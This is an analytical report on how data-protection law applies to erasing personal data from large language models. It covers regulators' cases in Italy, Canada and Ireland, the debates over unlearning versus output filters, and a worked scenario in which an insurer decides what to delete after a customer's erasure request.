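Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, began its ChatGPT case after a bug in March 2023 showed users the titles of other people's chats. The bug may also have exposed names, email addresses and parts of payment card details. On 30 March the Garante temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of personal data about people in Italy. It was also concerned that OpenAI had not properly informed people that it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT gave false information about people.

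Twelve days later the Garante set conditions for lifting the restriction. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) orders OpenAI to give people in Italy an online tool for objecting to the use of their data in training, even if they have never used ChatGPT. It also orders OpenAI to let people correct false data about them in ChatGPT's answers, or have the data erased if correction is "not possible according to state-of-the-art technology".

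This fallback makes little sense for weights, because a company that cannot correct one date of birth in a model probably cannot remove the date from the weights either. It can still block the date from appearing in answers. The Garante did not specify where OpenAI had to erase the data, so OpenAI could meet the condition without changing a model.

On 28 April OpenAI reported that Europeans could now use a form to object or ask for erasure, and that it was still researching how to make corrections (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, 2024). ChatGPT became available in Italy again. The Garante continued to check OpenAI's compliance, and objected in May that the company had run an information campaign without first agreeing the content with it.

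In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million and ordered another campaign, lasting six months. According to the summary in Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judgment on OpenAI's appeal, the Garante had found these infringements:

- OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 data breach to the Garante.
- It had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it began.
- Its privacy policy did not tell people enough.
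- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not carried out the information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

None of them concerned the right to erasure. The Garante objected to the legal basis for training, but it imposed only the fine and the campaign and did not order the destruction of a model.

The Tribunale di Roma suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds on 18 March 2026. In February 2024, while the Italian case was pending, the Irish DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment in the EU, which made the DPC the lead authority. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that were already complete by then. The court held that, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision, it should have transferred the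 entire case to Ireland. The court therefore never considered whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully.

Cross-Border Data Forum describes the annulled decision as the only final GDPR enforcement decision in Europe about the public launch of generative AI. It also points out that the 2023 restriction led OpenAI to introduce a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. The Garante could still appeal the March judgment, but even a successful appeal would restore only a fine and a publicity campaign.

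### Canada's recommendation to "untrain"

Canadian regulators have come closer than any other known authority to asking for personal data to be removed from a large language model. The federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in 2023. They published their findings in May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

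Canadian privacy law has no explicit right to erasure, but people can withdraw their consent. An organisation that has neither consent nor another legal basis for keeping data should delete it. The authorities found that OpenAI had trained the two models on personal data without valid consent. They recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models so that the models no longer used or disclosed such data about people in Canada, or demonstrate why it considered this impossible. In either case, they recommended that it keep the data out of new models.

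This recommendation covered the data of potentially millions of people. OpenAI replied that untraining was not feasible, partly because it has no record of which data changed which weights. It said it handles deletion requests by blocking the person's data in ChatGPT's answers and filtering it out of future training.

The investigation describes this blocking in more detail than OpenAI's public instructions do. OpenAI adds verified details, such as a name, to a blocklist, and filters check both prompts and answers against it. OpenAI can now block a single detail about a public figure while still letting ChatGPT discuss that person, which it could not do when Max Schrems complained about his date of birth.

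But OpenAI acts only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking. The authorities noted that such verification is often impossible, for example when many people share a name. They also had little evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work. The company reported that in an internal test, GPT-3.5 withheld private or sensitive information in 98% of cases and GPT-4 in 100%. It did not corroborate these figures, and its definition of such information was narrower than the legal definition of personal information.

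The authorities concluded that for these two models, OpenAI had failed to let people withdraw consent and have their data deleted, but its final commitments did not include untraining. OpenAI promised, among other things, to explain its training data more clearly, warn people who use ChatGPT without an account that it may train on their chats, and improve the files that users receive when they request their data.

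The federal commissioner considered the matter "conditionally resolved". OpenAI had developed a tool that masks names, addresses and other identifying details before training, and had used it for the models that ran ChatGPT at the time. The commissioner decided that this tool and the other safeguards now gave people an adequate way to request deletion from training datasets and answers, a finding that does not mention the models' weights.

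OpenAI had also retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Retiring a model ends its use, but if the company keeps the files, it still stores any personal data in the weights. The findings do not establish that OpenAI destroyed the files.

The provincial authorities were less satisfied. British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI had not obtained the consent their laws require for scraped data, and could not obtain it. They left that part of the case unresolved but did not order OpenAI to destroy a model. Quebec conditionally accepted OpenAI's handling of individual rights, but did not accept its position on consent or data retention.

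Quebec objected to OpenAI's retention of old training datasets. OpenAI now uses a restricted archive to store datasets it no longer needs for training, so that it can demonstrate the validity of past research. The federal commissioner accepted this for data that OpenAI collects lawfully in future, provided people can still exercise their rights over it. Quebec wants OpenAI either to tell users specifically about the archive or to destroy or anonymise the data once it has served its original purpose.

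OpenAI must send the authorities quarterly reports, with evidence, until it has met all its commitments. The FTC's and the PIPC's announcements describe less detailed follow-up for destroyed models. But OpenAI did not commit to removing anything from the weights, so the reports will not show whether personal data remains there.

### Commitments not to train on private messages

On 4 December 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that it had persuaded several companies not to train their models on private communications. The companies offer AI agents that can connect to a user's email or direct messages, and had planned to train on data from those messages. According to *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), such training would break the GDPR. The DPC is especially concerned about people who write to an agent's user, because they probably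 don't know that the agent can read their messages.

This would help the policyholder if her neighbour connected his mailbox to an agent, since she cannot opt out for him. But the agent may still read his messages, and the company may keep them in logs or memory.

The DPC does not name the companies or explain how it will check that they keep their commitments. It says it will work to ensure they do and will take further action where necessary. Several companies have also promised the DPC not to train on specially protected data, such as health information, but discussions about this are continuing. The statement does not mention any order to delete data or a model.

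The Data Protection Commission (DPC) often works this way. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which the DPC published in September, describes its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 as voluntary engagement, separate from formal inquiries, that aims to influence a product before it starts processing personal data. In June 2024, for example, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It started the training nearly a year later, with better notices, an improved way to object and more technical safeguards, according to Cross-Border Data Forum.

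Early intervention suits language models because removing data after training is so difficult. But it produces few public decisions, so other companies learn less about what the law requires, and people whose data is already in a model have no precedent to rely on.

### Why these orders are weak precedents for an erasure request

The table sets out what each authority asked for and who had to confirm the result.

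| Case | What the company had to delete or do | Reason | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Delete Facebook data and algorithms derived from it | Deceptive collection | Company's own confirmation |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Delete photos, face embeddings and models | Deception about face recognition and deletion | Sworn statements |
| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Delete children's data and models built with it | Collection without proper parental consent | Company's own reports |
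| Rite Aid, 2023 | Delete images and algorithms, and tell others to do so | Harmful use of face recognition | Company's own reports |
| Amazon Alexa, 2023 | Delete certain recordings, accounts and location data | Children's data kept too long, sometimes after deletion requests | Company's own reports |
| X/Grok, 2024 | Stop training on EU users' posts | Dispute over whether the training was lawful | Undertaking to the court |
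| Alipay, 2025 | Destroy the scoring model | Data sent abroad without consent | None announced |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Have prompts sent to another company destroyed | Data sent abroad without consent | No result known |
| OpenAI in Italy, 2023–2026 | Offer tools for objection, correction and erasure | Several suspected GDPR infringements | OpenAI reported back; a court annulled the later fine |
| OpenAI in Canada, 2026 | Untrain its models (recommended, but not among its commitments) | Training without valid consent | Quarterly reports on other commitments |
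| Several companies in Ireland, 2026 | Not train on private communications | Training would break the GDPR | Monitoring by the DPC |

None of these cases produced an order to remove one identified person's data from a large model's weights. One may exist, because the searches covered only the cases named here and the FTC's deletion orders, not court databases or every national authority's decisions. noyb's pending complaint about the false murder story could lead to such an order, since noyb asks the authority to make OpenAI fine-tune its model. The best-known court orders about ChatGPT's data, in the *New York Times* case, required OpenAI to keep data.

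Everalbum and Alipay had to destroy models because of how they, or their partners, had obtained the data. The authorities did not need to find anyone's data in the weights. The policyholder's request does depend on whether the model retains anything about her, so these orders do not settle it, although they are sometimes treated as precedents for erasing a person from a model.

Her request may also be valid even though the training was lawful, for example if she consented at the time and has since withdrawn her consent. If an authority made the insurer destroy a lawfully trained model for this reason, it would be going well beyond what the FTC did in the Everalbum case, where the company had misled its customers from the start.

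Destroying a model is also a different technical task from removing one person's data from it. To destroy a model, a company deletes its files and any copies, without having to preserve the model's abilities. Approximate unlearning has not solved the problem of removing one person while keeping everything else. Clarifai's ability to certify that it deleted its models therefore does not show that OpenAI could certify the deletion of one person's data from GPT-4.

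European authorities can also act against unlawful training without waiting for a request. In a 2024 case about a Hungarian municipality, the Court of Justice held that an authority may order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if the person concerned has not asked for it. According to the EDPB's opinion on AI models, an authority may order the erasure of a whole dataset or the model itself if erasing only the unlawfully processed part of the dataset is not possible and the order is proportionate.

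The two routes overlap when someone requests erasure because the processing was unlawful. If the insurer had no legal basis for fine-tuning on customers' emails, the policyholder could request erasure on that ground, and the authority could order the insurer to destroy the whole adapter. The insurer could train a replacement without the emails in a few hours. Destroying a base model would disrupt every company that had built on it, so an authority would have much more difficulty showing that the order was proportionate.

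## Should model-level or system-level measures carry the compliance burden?

A model-level measure changes the weights, for example by retraining a model without someone's data. A system-level measure leaves the weights alone and acts on the parts around them, for example by deleting an index entry, purging a log or filtering answers. The published disagreement is about the weights, and there is little dispute about indexes, logs and caches. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz & Datenschutz*, a guide from Germany's digital industry association, advises companies to generally refuse requests to erase data from a trained language model, but even it tells them to delete users' conversations promptly on request.

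### The argument that the weights must change

*Algorithms that forget* (Juliussen, Rui and Johansen, 2023) takes the strictest position. In the passage that Graßhoff and colleagues quote, it argues that a request for full retraining has a legal basis in Article 17, because the article lets people have their personal data erased, including from a model, and full retraining is the only current method with a proven guarantee of erasure.

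Developers of existing models have few ways to guarantee erasure from the weights short of retraining. Sharded training and replay give the same guarantee as retraining, but only if the developer prepared for them before training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can make an existing model such as Llama 3 405B compatible with these methods. Approximate unlearning has no comparable guarantee and has done badly in tests. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* finds it debatable whether an approximation could count as the complete and permanent erasure that some privacy laws envisage.

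The argument is weaker where it moves from what retraining guarantees to what the law entitles people to. Article 17 requires controllers to erase data but doesn't specify how they must do so or prove that they have. Retraining also doesn't guarantee the removal of records that the developer overlooked, such as the neighbour's email.

In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, says companies should delete the source data everywhere and exclude the person's data from all future training, but need not retrain if three conditions hold: the training was lawful, the request comes from one person, and tests show that the model is not memorising or leaking data. If any condition fails, retraining is an option again. Kota acknowledges that no authority has tested this position in enforcement.

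Kota also argues that one person's influence is diluted across billions of parameters. That is true on average, but memorisation is uneven, so dilution doesn't help someone whose record the model has retained. The condition about testing matters more, because a model that retains nothing about the policyholder has none of her data to erase. If tests do bring out her data, Kota would reconsider retraining too.

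The two positions therefore conflict mainly over models that pass their tests but might still hold personal data. A proven guarantee is most valuable for these models, but whether it justifies the computing it requires depends on the model. The insurer can get one with a few hours of computing, so Juliussen and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable for its fine-tuned model. For a base model, the developer would have to repeat a training run over trillions of tokens to remove a fact that nobody has managed to extract. This is hard to justify for one lawful record, although cost is not among the exceptions in Article 17.

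### The argument that removal and suppression are different goals

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue that research on unlearning has merged two goals, even though achieving one does not achieve the other. The first is to remove the influence of certain training data from a model, and the second is to suppress certain content in its outputs.

CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because some of those images are people's own photographs that show the character. Similarly, suppose a developer retrains a model without any of a patient's records. A user who enters the patient's address and other details may still get a correct statement about her health, because the model has learned from similar patients.

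Suppression has the opposite weakness because it leaves the information in the weights. The researchers therefore want policymakers to decide which goal a rule should serve, and to ask for reasonable best efforts instead of perfect results.

Their most useful point for erasure requests is that the right measure depends on the complaint. If someone objects that a company trained on her data without consent, a filter doesn't address her objection, but removing her data does, even if the model can still guess things about her from other people's data. If she objects to what a chatbot tells people about her, removing her records may not change what it says.

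This argument shows that neither measure is enough alone, but not that removal is unnecessary. Bogen and colleagues suggest that in many cases people's real concern is the outputs. But storage alone counts as processing under the GDPR, so a company cannot defend a filter just by showing that the system no longer outputs the data.

*Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) cites both papers as reasons to doubt unlearning as a way to implement the right to be forgotten. The two papers support different remedies, but both give reasons not to treat approximate unlearning as erasure.

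A company can also use both kinds of measure. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad) recommends exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests, lighter filters for everyday safety, and remedies proportionate to the harm. The insurer can follow this advice by retraining its adapter. A base-model developer often has no affordable exact method to combine with the filter.

### The argument that outputs are what matter

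In summer 2025 Germany's federal data-protection commissioner consulted the public on personal data in language models. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) summarises the 30 submissions. On people's rights, 76% favoured measures at system level and 4% considered unlearning usable. The summary describes filters as treating the symptoms, but also as the only practical option at present. Because more than half of the submissions came from business, these figures are better evidence of what companies prefer than of what the law requires.

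Two of the industry submissions argue in detail against requiring erasure inside the model. Bitkom (2025) argues that a model learns statistical patterns and does not store data as a database does. It says that changing or deleting one person's data would require full retraining, which it considers unreasonable in most cases. It concludes that people should exercise their rights over the data before training and over the outputs afterwards, "but not inside the model".

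*Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), by the digital business association BVDW, adds that most of the potential harm lies in outputs. It says that almost all known cases of extraction involve frequently repeated text or public figures. It also cites Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.X models, which estimated that about 0.2% of outputs were memorised and found no personal information in them.

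The evidence is weaker than BVDW suggests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted personal information from ChatGPT, and a low average rate for one family of models is weak evidence about any particular person. Both associations also name retraining as a way to delete data, so the claim that deletion is impossible amounts to a claim that it is expensive.

Even on the two industry associations' account, the insurer can't assume that its model is anonymous, because it fine-tuned the model on its customers' emails. BVDW argues that modern language models are generally anonymous, but only if, among other conditions, nobody has fine-tuned them on data about individual users. Bitkom considers extracting personal data impractical in most controlled settings, especially without fine-tuning on data about identifiable people, but adds that a company that uses personal data to develop a model further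 is responsible for the anonymity of the result.

The industry position is stronger for base models because they cost much more to retrain. The DSK has named the operation of models with memorised personal data as a possible subject for new legislation, which suggests that the German authorities do not consider the matter settled.

### How far the comparison with search engines goes

BVDW compares output filters to the way search engines handle the right to be forgotten. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man complained that searching for his name led to old newspaper notices about the auction of his property to recover debts. The Court of Justice held that Google had to remove such links from the results for his name, even though the newspaper could leave the pages online.

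A chatbot that repeats the newspaper article about the policyholder raises a similar problem. The newspaper can rely on press freedom, while the chatbot makes it easier for anyone who types her name to find out about her. Filtering the chatbot's answers about her would reduce that effect without changing the article.

A second case about Google, in 2019, suggests how effective such a filter might need to be. The Court required measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching the links by searching for the person's name, but it did not require Google to remove the links from its sites worldwide. Bogen and colleagues consider output suppression the closest match to this ruling, which did not necessarily require Google to delete the information from its underlying storage. By analogy, a filter could be good enough without being perfect,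 though the Court was discussing people who switch between national versions of a search engine, not people who attack a filter.

The comparison also fails because the page that stayed online in *Google Spain* belonged to the newspaper, whereas a model's developer holds its own copy of the article in the training data, and perhaps another in the weights. The newspaper's reasons for publishing do not automatically justify the developer's copy. Google stores copies of pages in its index too, but the ruling was about the list of results, so it does not establish that a company may keep its own copy as long as that copy is hidden.

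Checking that a filter keeps a model from revealing a fact is harder than checking that Google has removed a link, because the model can output the same fact in many different wordings. Other companies may also run the model's weights on their own machines without the filter, whereas Google keeps control of its index.

The comparison hardly applies to the policyholder's emails. No newspaper published them, and no public interest requires them to remain available. The insurer holds the originals, the index and the fine-tuned model, so it resembles both a publisher and a search engine.

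### Five criteria for choosing a measure

The following criteria combine the arguments above for a controller that has to choose between deletion, retraining and a filter. No authority has adopted them.

- **Can anyone address the record?** If the controller can find the record and remove it separately, it should delete it. A filter is then no substitute.
- **Who can reach the weights?** A filter protects people only if everyone who uses the model has to go through it.
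- **How much harm would follow if the data came out?** A diagnosis needs stronger protection than a flooded kitchen.
- **What would removal cost this controller?** The insurer can't refuse to retrain a small adapter because retraining a base model is expensive. Cost should also count for much less if the training was unlawful.
- **Can anyone check the result?** A controller can search an index for deleted passages, document a retraining run and measure how much a filter misses. Approximate unlearning does poorly on this criterion.

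The first criterion settles what to do with indexes, logs and training files, unless one of the exceptions in Article 17 applies. The other criteria matter for weights. If retraining is affordable, the controller should retrain even if it has a good filter. If retraining is unaffordable and tests show that the model reveals the data, a filter can be the main measure as long as users cannot easily bypass it, the possible harm is limited and the controller has measured how much data it misses. The controller should also leave the data out of the next training run.

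If the filter fails one of these conditions, the controller should restrict access to the model, retrain it early or withdraw it. If careful tests find nothing about the person, the controller only needs to keep her data out of the next training run.

### A decision for each of the policyholder's copies

Suppose the policyholder's request is valid, her claim is closed and no lawsuit is likely. The insurer had a lawful basis for training on her emails but must now stop using them. The developer supplies the base model under licence to known customers. The newspaper article reports only that her kitchen flooded. Backups are kept for 90 days.

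Day 0 is the day the insurer receives her request, and it must reply within one month. The other deadlines in the table are judgements about what "without undue delay" allows.

| Copy | Who acts | Decision | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages and embeddings in the index | Insurer | Delete every passage about her and stop the next synchronisation from restoring it | Day 7; physical clean-up by day 30 |
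| File assembled for fine-tuning | Insurer | Delete her emails and other people's passages about her | Day 7 |
| Fine-tuned weights | Insurer, with the host | Filter answers about her, retrain from the base model without her data, then delete the old adapter | Filter on day 1; new adapter by day 30 |
| Insurer's log | Insurer | Delete her chats, then passages about her in staff chats | Day 1 for her chats; day 7 for the rest |
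| Host's log | Insurer identifies the entries; host deletes them | Delete | Instruction on day 1; deletion by day 7 |
| Answer cache | Insurer | Empty it after the index deletion, and again when the new adapter starts | Day 7 and day 30 |
| Host's prompt cache | Host | Let the entries expire | Day 8, if they last at most 24 hours |
| Backups | Insurer and host | Leave them unchanged, but repeat the deletions after any restore | Day 97 for the index, logs and training file; day 120 for the old adapter |
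| Article in the developer's stored training data | Developer, once she writes to it | Delete it and keep it out of future runs | One month after her request to the developer |
| Article in the base model's weights | Developer; insurer for its own copy | Test for it, and filter it if it comes out | Filter within the same month; removal with the next base model |

The insurer should retrain its adapter even if the filter works well, because retraining takes hours and the insurer can document exactly which data it left out. The filter covers the weeks the insurer needs to find all the passages, retrain and test the result. Once the new adapter is in use, the insurer should delete the filter rule, which contains the policyholder's name, unless it still needs the rule for the article.

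The decision is different for the article because retraining the base model would cost far more and the article could do her little harm. The developer knows its customers and can require them by contract to apply a filter. If tests find nothing, the developer shouldn't add a filter, because that would put her name on the filter's list for no benefit.

In its reply, the insurer should name the base model, tell her where to write to the model's developer, and say that the last backup copy will be gone by day 120.

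### How the decisions change with the facts

If the base model is open-weight, the decisions to retrain the adapter and about the emails, logs, caches and backups stay the same. But the download doesn't include the developer's filter, so the insurer has to test its own copy for the article and, if necessary, install a filter by day 30 without waiting for the developer.

The developer should still leave the article out of the next version, but this achieves less here because the developer cannot recall the old weights. It can do much more before publishing a model, by testing for personal data while it still holds the only copy.

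Suppose the emails and the article both mention a diagnosis. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. If the insurer relied on her consent and she withdraws it, the cost of retraining is a weak reason to keep the data.

The insurer should switch off the adapter on day 1 instead of running it behind a filter for up to a month. The assistant can use the base model and the cleaned index in the meantime. If the insurer encrypts each record with its own key, it should destroy the keys to her records on day 1 rather than wait for the backups to expire.

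Retraining does not stop the model from guessing her diagnosis from details that an employee types in. The insurer should therefore also block any answer about a customer's health that no retrieved document supports, which protects her without the rule having to name her.

The developer should add its filter at once and test it with many more prompts. If the diagnosis still gets through, the developer should withdraw that version of the model or retrain it early, even at considerable cost.

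Suppose the assistant falsely tells an employee that the policyholder has a conviction for insurance fraud. The insurer should block the statement on day 1, then ask the same questions with retrieval on and off to find out where it came from. If a document in the index contains the accusation, the insurer should delete or correct it. If no document does, deleting training data won't solve the problem.

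Bogen and colleagues distinguish between a statement that a system has generated and stored, which the operator may have to delete, and a model's ability to generate it, for which suppression may be more suitable. The insurer should therefore delete the accusation from its logs, its cache and any claim file an employee copied it into, unless the policyholder wants a copy kept as evidence. If the insurer passed the accusation to another company, it has to tell that company about the correction or erasure.

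The insurer still retrains the adapter by day 30 because of her emails, but this time it keeps the filter afterwards, since the new adapter may generate the same false accusation. If the base model also generates it, the developer needs a lasting filter too, because there is no record to leave out of the next training run.
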